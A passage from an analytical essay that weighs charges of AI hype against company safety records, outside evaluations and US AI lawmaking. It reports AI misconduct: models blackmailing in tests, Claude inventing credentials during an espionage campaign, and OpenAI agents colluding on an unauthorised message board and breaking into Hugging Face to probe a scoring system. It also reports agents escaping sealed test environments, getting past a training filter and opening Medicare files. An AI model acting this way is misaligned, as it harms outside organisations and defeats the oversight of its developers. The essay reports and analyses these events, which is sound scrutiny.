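The figure of 80% to 90% is especially hard to assess because it depends on what one counts. Any program that sends thousands of requests, even a simple automatic scanner, will account for nearly all the requests in a campaign. If one counted important decisions instead, the four to six that people made might be most of them. Anthropic also corrected its first account of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. The newsletter *Agentic espionage* repeats the first, much higher figure.

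The same newsletter suggested that the attack might be good news for American AI companies, since Chinese spies had apparently preferred Claude to anything available in China. So the report probably worked as an advertisement for at least some readers. But Anthropic also admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and had sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. Such an admission would be unusual in an advertisement, which suggests that the report wasn't written only to impress.

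None of the victims appears to have publicly confirmed the story, and no outside investigator seems to have published evidence for or against Anthropic's main claims. By the summer of 2026, good independent evidence that AI models could carry out long attacks with little help had made the story more plausible. But that evidence doesn't show that this attack happened as Anthropic described, and the claims about how much of the work the AI did, who the attackers were and how many intrusions succeeded still rest on Anthropic's word.

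### Claude Mythos Preview and "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws in their software before criminals had similar tools. The American Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve were worried enough to summon the heads of the country's largest banks.

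Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing", and Yann LeCun was also sceptical. Gary Marcus wrote that the threat was overblown and that he felt "to a certain degree" that Anthropic had played everyone.

Fast Company reports that soon after Altman's remark about Mythos, a competitor's product, OpenAI released a new security tool and restricted access to it. OpenAI may also have thought such tools were dangerous, in which case Altman's criticism was unfair, or it may have noticed how well the restriction worked as publicity. Either way, his remark is poor evidence about Mythos, because he hadn't tested it and stood to gain if people thought less of it.

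The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no shares in Anthropic, tested the company's Mythos model on a simulated corporate network that the institute had built. To take over the whole network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, starting with looking around. Mythos completed all 32 in three out of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, but even one success shows that the model can complete the attack.

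The institute also described the test's limits. The simulated network had no security staff defending it and lacked some of the defensive software a real company would have. The model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. Many real networks are badly defended, so the result is still worrying, but it doesn't support the idea that no computer was safe.

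This result refutes the claim that the announcement was only a stunt. It does not refute Marcus's more moderate view, since a threat can be both real and overblown. How overblown it was depends partly on how much better Mythos was than models anyone could already buy. Some programmers reported finding previously unknown security flaws with those models too. If they were right, Anthropic's claims about Mythos are easier to believe, but withholding it from the public protected people less than it seemed to.

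The thousands of flaws are harder for outsiders to verify than test results. Anthropic can't publish the details of a flaw until it is fixed, because attackers would use them. This secrecy is sensible, but it would also hide any exaggeration. The maintainers of the affected software can confirm a flaw once they have fixed it, and they have no reason to invent faults in their own work. In the meantime, a company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each report, which reveals nothing about the flaw but can later prove that the report existed at that time. Neither method shows how serious the flaws were taken together, which is what people were arguing about.

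No public evidence settles whether Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly out of caution or mainly to attract attention, and it could have been both. The restriction drew interest from banks and software companies, which also had the most to lose if the model had been released without warning.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the other four cases, outsiders argued about whether to believe a company's announcement, but in this one the victim spoke first. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts a huge collection of open AI models, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, programs that use software tools to pursue a task without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack.

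METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research each published their own technical report at the same time.

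No prominent critic seems to have made a serious case that OpenAI staged the incident to show off its models, though some people online may well have said so. Such a case would be difficult to make. Hugging Face would have had to take part, even though a security breach is embarrassing for a company that other firms trust with their models and data. It also had little to gain from helping to frighten lawmakers about AI, because its business depends on open models, which such fears usually threaten. METR would have had to be either fooled or complicit, which would add to the list of liars that Keeley warned about.

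A more reasonable sceptic could accept the facts but object to calling them a rebellion. METR's findings give this view some support. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers, and nothing in that resembles a plan to overthrow humanity. But this is not very reassuring, because such a mundane motive was enough to make hundreds of agents break into another company, and many ordinary tasks could supply a motive at least as strong.

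Outsiders know more about what the agents did than why they did it. Hugging Face could examine the damage to its own systems, but METR's account of the agents' reasoning must depend largely on records that OpenAI kept. The text a model writes while working on a task is useful evidence of its aims, but it may be incomplete. Whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner that its agents were attacking somebody is a separate question about negligence or concealment, not hype.

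### When the charge held

The five disputes had different outcomes partly because the critics made different accusations. The table shows what outsiders could and couldn't establish.

| Case | Best evidence from outside the company | How the charge of hype fared | Still unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Copies built by other groups, and months with no visible misuse | Largely right about this model and its publicity | Secret use by governments or criminals |
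| Blackmail tests | The same behaviour in rival companies' models, with the code published | Wrong about the finding, right about some headlines | How often it would happen in ordinary use |
| Espionage report | Almost none | Undecided | The AI's share of the work, who the attackers were, and how far they got |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The British government's simulated attack | Wrong that it was only a stunt, undecided on whether the danger was overblown | Success against well-defended networks, and the total seriousness of the flaws |
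| Hugging Face | The victim's own disclosure and METR's investigation | Wrong, if anyone seriously made it | Why the agents did it |

The accusation of hype held up best when it was about the degree of danger or how a finding was presented. GPT-2 was less dangerous than the headlines implied, and a 96% blackmail rate sounds more alarming than it should to anyone who hasn't read about the set-up. The accusation was weakest when critics denied that there was anything behind a claim, because a single successful attack in a fair test is enough to refute that. The milder claim that a danger is overstated can take much more evidence to refute.

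In each dispute that was settled, the deciding evidence was outside the company's control. It came from people who had their own copy of the model, from a government laboratory with its own test, or from the victim of an attack. Arguments about who stood to gain settled nothing. Anthropic had about as much to gain from the espionage report as from the Mythos announcement, but we know much more about Mythos because someone else was allowed to try it. A company that wants people to believe a warning will probably do better by giving a sceptical outsider access than by explaining how sincere it is.

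None of these checks showed what executives privately believed, so the strict charge of hype remains unproven in all five cases. The charge looks unlikely to be true where the danger turned out to be real. The question is more open in the espionage case, because outsiders can't yet tell how accurate the report was.

The critics have track records too. LeCun dismissed the warnings about GPT-2, the espionage report and Mythos. He was largely right about GPT-2 and at least partly wrong about Mythos. His dismissals reflect a consistent view that today's language models are much more limited than their makers think. But a critic who dismisses nearly every warning gives listeners little help in deciding which ones to take seriously. Marcus's verdict on Mythos was more informative because he called the threat overblown without dismissing it entirely.

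We can't tell from these five cases how often the charge of hype is right. They are famous cases, and people tend to remember a warning because it came true or because it was embarrassing. A list like this would leave out a company's exaggeration that nobody checked and a sound warning that nobody disputed. The critics' record here is therefore a poor guide to the next announcement, even if every verdict in the table is correct.

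## The companies' record: promises, disclosures and outside checks

Outsiders can check a warning by testing the model. A safety assurance is harder to check because it is often a promise about the company's own behaviour, most of which happens in private. People who distrust AI companies often say the companies have broken promises before. Documents show that this is partly true, though a broken promise isn't always a sign of dishonesty.

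### Scoring companies against their pledges

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made the same eight voluntary AI commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people probe their models for dangerous behaviour, to protect the models' parameters from theft, and to report publicly on what the models can and can't do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched the companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024, for proof that each company had met each item.

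OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, averaging 17% in the paper's summary but 23% in its detailed results. The figures differ apparently because Palantir is counted as a complete failure in the summary and a complete success in the detailed results.

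Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, which is only about halfway between the agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, the companies promised to protect children, but nobody specified what would count as doing so.

The main objection to such a score is that a company can raise it by publishing more, without behaving any better. A company gets no credit for guarding its models well if it doesn't say how, even though secrecy may be part of good security. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to do anyway to sell the models. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made audio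 and images. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks and news reports, to judge every company on what it chose to disclose. This was fair between companies, but it meant nothing a journalist uncovered about OpenAI in 2024 could count against the company. OpenAI's 83% is best understood as the share of items for which it has given the public some evidence, not the share of its promises it has kept.

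The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used evidence on 37 indicators, including news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. Five of the nine companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The table shows the overall grades and those for two of the areas. Existential safety is how well prepared a company is to prevent extinction or a permanent loss of control.

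| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | D- | F |

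The top three companies all got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, as one would expect if publishing information were easier than acting on safety. But sharing information doesn't explain their lead. Averaging only the other five areas lowers their scores by at most 0.15 points, on a scale where a C is worth 2, and leaves them in the same order.

Much of the evidence in those other areas also comes from what companies publish, which is harder to correct for. For example, the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI but couldn't be sure that it doesn't have one, although a company with a good safety team has every reason to mention it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3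 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect that summer's break-ins by AI agents.

The institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, and one of the seven experts leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, so a company could reasonably suspect that the grading was harsh. The index's most damaging finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. This finding doesn't depend on the grades, and anyone can check it by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

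### Promises that became expensive

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They also couldn't tell anyone the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees it would not take their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

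Altman may have signed the documents without reading every clause, but people at OpenAI wrote and enforced the terms. The terms also weaken Keeley's point that large organisations leak, because people leak less if talking could cost them most of their savings. The silence of former OpenAI employees before May 2024 was therefore poor evidence that they had nothing to report. Meta has restrained its critics too. The Future of Life Institute says the company has a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermines it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

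OpenAI also seems to have broken its 2023 promise to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research. In May 2024 people familiar with the safety research team told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. OpenAI broke up the team the same month, less than a year into a four-year programme.

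Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, was to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that commits it to pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. In place of the old promise, it offered regular public reports on its models' risks and its plans for reducing them.

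Anthropic's argument is serious, and the company announced the change openly. But it had competitors in 2023 too, and could easily have foreseen that they might not stop. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back, most likely because its rivals keep going. People who found the original pledge reassuring were relying on Anthropic to keep it in that situation. The index's reviewers call such changes "moving goalposts", and the institute recommends that Anthropic reverse this one.

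### Slow and voluntary disclosures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The delay before OpenAI noticed and the delay before it told Australia raise different questions. For about two months OpenAI didn't know what its own agent had done, which suggests poor monitoring but not concealment. It then knew for somewhere between ten days and six weeks before it told the government. It may have spent part of that time working out what the agent had opened, but Australian officials could do nothing about the files until they heard. European law normally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator. The rule covers data that the company itself is responsible for, so the comparison isn't exact, but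 it shows that companies can report a breach before they fully understand it.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. The lawsuit could matter more for any internal messages it reveals, which would show who knew of each incident and when.

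On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. The reports were embarrassing for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company determined to hide its accidents would not have volunteered them. But some of the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic either missed a break-in for months or waited to report it. It also came forward soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, when it had good reason to search its records and speak before somebody else did.

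### Pauses and a shelved model

The companies have also taken steps that delayed their work and cost them money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's agents got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

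These acts are better evidence of sincerity than any statement, because an idle training run wastes expensive equipment and gives competitors time to catch up. But they are not conclusive. OpenAI paused after incidents that it had to contain anyway, while senators and journalists were watching, so the pauses show that it will stop after an accident, not that it would stop to prevent one. OpenAI also seems to have lost time rather than a product by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. By December, the blogger thezvi was reviewing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #197* and complaining that it had become less useful in many ways. The delay served its purpose if OpenAI fixed the fault before releasing the successor, but outsiders would need access to the tests to know whether it did.

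Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 also shows that a company's formal promises are a poor guide to what it will do. It dropped its pledge to pause in February, then paused some of its work anyway in August. A voluntary pause is useful while it lasts, but people outside the company can't count on another one.

### Who checks, who pays and who may publish

Government institutes have the fewest ties to the companies, since taxpayers pay for them. But the UK AI Security Institute could not test Claude Mythos Preview until Anthropic provided it. Early arrangements in the US left developers even more control. In 2025 the company Scale AI became an outside tester for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explained that developers could take the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the institute.

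By the summer of 2026 American officials were more forceful. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners because the government wanted time to assess it, and that Anthropic had earlier received a similar request about two of its models. Government assessments give the public some protection but may not inform it, because officials can act on what they find without publishing it.

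Non-profits such as METR are freer to publish, but they also depend on the companies for access. METR's staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face intrusion with only six days on site, up from the two OpenAI initially allowed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but this admission comes from the investigators' own report. Their findings are still much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but the investigators could easily have missed something.

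Paid auditors are about to become more common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the developers that signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 agreed to independent audits, and that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the client, and a stronger one if it also sells the client other services. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

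Anthropic's first choice of evaluator had a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to examine its safety practices, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should examine a developer's safety practices while doing other significant business with it.

### Have the companies let the evaluators in?

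Accenture's appointment was part of a promise that Anthropic and OpenAI both made on 12 September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator who can watch training and question staff might find problems that never appear when outsiders test a finished model, and could also check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

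The companies were soon bargaining over the terms. By 22 September OpenAI had published principles for evaluators. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them. Security researchers often allow this for software flaws, and it makes sense for any fault that an attacker could exploit. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a safety rule, because publishing it wouldn't help an attacker. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

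Anthropic then gave METR most of what it had promised. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest and can't publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic says it may expand those rights later.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's and SecureBio's terms at Anthropic with those of three of the four evaluators at OpenAI.

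| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged papers and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
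| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and employees, for four months | Its findings after redactions, but nothing employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Its findings after redactions, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

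The clearest evidence that OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise comes from Transluce, one of the evaluators OpenAI chose. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and office space. OpenAI also approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, which could matter a lot because a company's most capable models are often ones it hasn't released. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority should at least see them.

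Limits on evaluators' access to staff may matter as much as limits on their access to models. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may well deter employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

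The evaluators won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work, which makes the other restrictions less harmful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers should therefore be able to tell where OpenAI withheld information, even though they won't learn what it was.

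### Bad faith, error and pressure

The exit agreements are the best evidence of bad faith in this record, because OpenAI must have drafted a secret, lifelong ban on criticism deliberately. But they show only that OpenAI wanted to stop people criticising it, as many companies do. A claim that it knew of a specific danger and hid it needs evidence about that danger as well.

The agent's intrusion into the Medicare files is evidence of error, at least until August, because OpenAI had nothing to gain from it. OpenAI may have spent the weeks between learning of the intrusion and telling Australia investigating carefully, arguing internally, or hoping nobody would find out. Its internal messages would differ in each case, but the delay looks the same from outside.

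Anthropic's change of policy looks like the result of commercial pressure. The company said it couldn't stop while others continued, and it changed the written policy instead of quietly ignoring it. The change would be bad faith only if Anthropic had never intended to keep the promise, and no published evidence shows that.

Altman's promise of employee-like access is harder to classify. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, calls it an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. Korbak has reason to be hostile, because OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, but his explanation is more charitable than an accusation of lying. Altman may have posted the promise before asking what it would require. As thezvi notes, OpenAI presented the new programme as fulfilling its commitments under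 the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, which doesn't help its case.

The firings could be more serious than the missed promise. thezvi writes that OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for some form of improper information sharing while working with outsiders on safety. That was ordinary discipline if they gave away trade secrets unrelated to safety, but much closer to concealment if they told evaluators about risks the company wanted to keep quiet. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

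Whether a company broke a promise under pressure or in bad faith matters a lot when judging the people there, but less when deciding whether to rely on its next promise. Suppose one company abandons a promise because competition forces it to, and another because it never meant to keep it. As long as the competition continues, a similar promise from either is about equally likely to fail. If the pressure eased, for example because a law bound every developer to the same rule, the first company would probably comply willingly, while the second would look for a way around it.

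OpenAI has agreed with Transluce to plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader access, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce has said it will publish what access it asked for in the first six weeks and what OpenAI refused. If there are few refusals and the second assessment goes ahead on better terms, OpenAI will appear to have kept its promise late. If OpenAI refuses requests that Anthropic granted to METR, it will have trouble arguing that they were impractical.

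## The record of lawmaking: what distrust and the charge of hype did to AI rules

Distrust of AI companies can push lawmakers toward regulation or away from it. In most polls, voters who don't trust the companies to police themselves tend to want laws. But someone who thinks a company exaggerates danger to win favourable laws has a reason to oppose any law the company supports, so the charge of hype is useful to people who want fewer rules.

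Evidence that the charge of hype changed a law would include a governor giving it as the reason for a veto, witnesses pressing it at hearings, or votes shifting after legislators heard it. Public statements are only moderately good evidence, since politicians can give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. Amendments are better evidence because they show what a bill's sponsors had to give up. Bills also fail for reasons unrelated to hype. Companies lobby against costly rules, many American politicians fear falling behind China, and a president can turn a bill into a test of party loyalty.

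### California's first attempt

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener sponsored SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophes such as major cyberattacks. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Some opponents of the bill also disputed the danger it was meant to address. Yann LeCun wrote that such regulation rested on an illusion of existential risk, promoted by a handful of delusional think tanks. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation and discrimination. Investors said the bill would burden start-ups and open models. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom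 Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. After Wiener accepted many of its amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Wiener also made concessions to developers of open models. The requirement to be able to shut a model down was narrowed to models the developer still controlled, and someone who adapted another company's model took on the main duties only after spending $10 million on it. So complaints about who would bear the costs did influence the bill. These complaints don't depend on the charge of hype, since someone terrified of AI could make them too.

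In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could therefore give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it unreasonable to apply strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not accuse anyone of hype or regulatory capture, and his statements suggest that he did not think the danger was invented to sell AI.

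Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. He began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and two weeks earlier he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open models. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked him for protecting innovation. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, complained in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that he had ignored what voters wanted. Concern for a valuable local industry explains the veto better than the charge of hype does.

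### SB 53 and an accusation from the White House

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom said he was enlisting leading researchers to help design better safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In June 2025 the researchers recommended a policy of "trust but verify" and cited the tobacco companies' concealment as one example. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of their advice. It requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. It left out the earlier bill's shutdown rule, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

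SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would break this rule by warning of a catastrophic danger it knew to be imaginary, or by falsely claiming to have a danger under control. Most of the law's heavier duties fall on companies with annual revenue over $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of that revenue, so bad publicity may deter these companies more.

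Anthropic endorsed SB 53. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Vice-President JD Vance had expressed a milder suspicion in Paris that February, saying that people should ask whom a rule benefits when a massive company requests it.

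Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Clark's description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei published a longer rebuttal, in which he pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, according to Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

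The accusation about start-ups is easy to check, and for SB 53 it is mostly wrong. It is also hard to believe that Anthropic was principally responsible for the states' activity. A trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Three months before Sacks's post, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic had campaigned against the ban, but so had governors and child-safety groups, and no company could have won 99 Senate votes on its own. The charge of fear-mongering is harder to settle because it concerns Clark's sincerity, and Sacks offered no evidence that Clark didn't mean what he wrote.

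In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. His allies had been trying to block such laws since the spring, so Sacks's accusation probably helped justify an existing policy.

The next February the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill and considered it unfixable. The sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, and his bill put its heaviest duties on developers with revenue of at least $500 million. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Many issues affect a primary, but Republican voters evidently didn't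 think the bill disqualified him.

### Subpoenas and campaign money

OpenAI had its own suspicions about who was behind its critics. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home. Calvin was a lawyer for Encode, a small non-profit that had helped to promote SB 53. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming an ordinary for-profit company, and it sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it.

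Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that began opposing its restructuring around the time of the lawsuit. Calvin said Musk had nothing to do with Encode, and that the subpoena also demanded Encode's private messages about SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. The Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group, also denied taking Musk's money. Joshua Achiam, then a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

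OpenAI's suspicion was itself a conspiracy theory by Douglas and Sutton's definition, since it involved rivals secretly paying for a public campaign. It wasn't absurd, because Musk had given money years earlier to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. A question about funding was also relevant to the lawsuit, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed a non-profit's messages about a state safety bill. The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, but answering one takes time and lawyers, and a group with a handful of staff may not have enough of either next time.

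Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York and was running for Congress. At least one advertisement against him didn't argue that AI is harmless, but attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software firm that does work for immigration officers. Campaign consultants would presumably have used the charge of hype more if they thought it moved ordinary voters.

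### The audit laws that OpenAI supported

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", a clear case of a lawmaker giving distrust as the reason for a law. The recent break-ins by AI agents must have helped the laws pass, and they affected opinion about the danger of AI as well as about the companies.

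Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts certain AI audits to be registered with the state. It prohibits auditors from having a financial or other interest that would impair their objectivity, and from assessing their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier of state-approved auditors. But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

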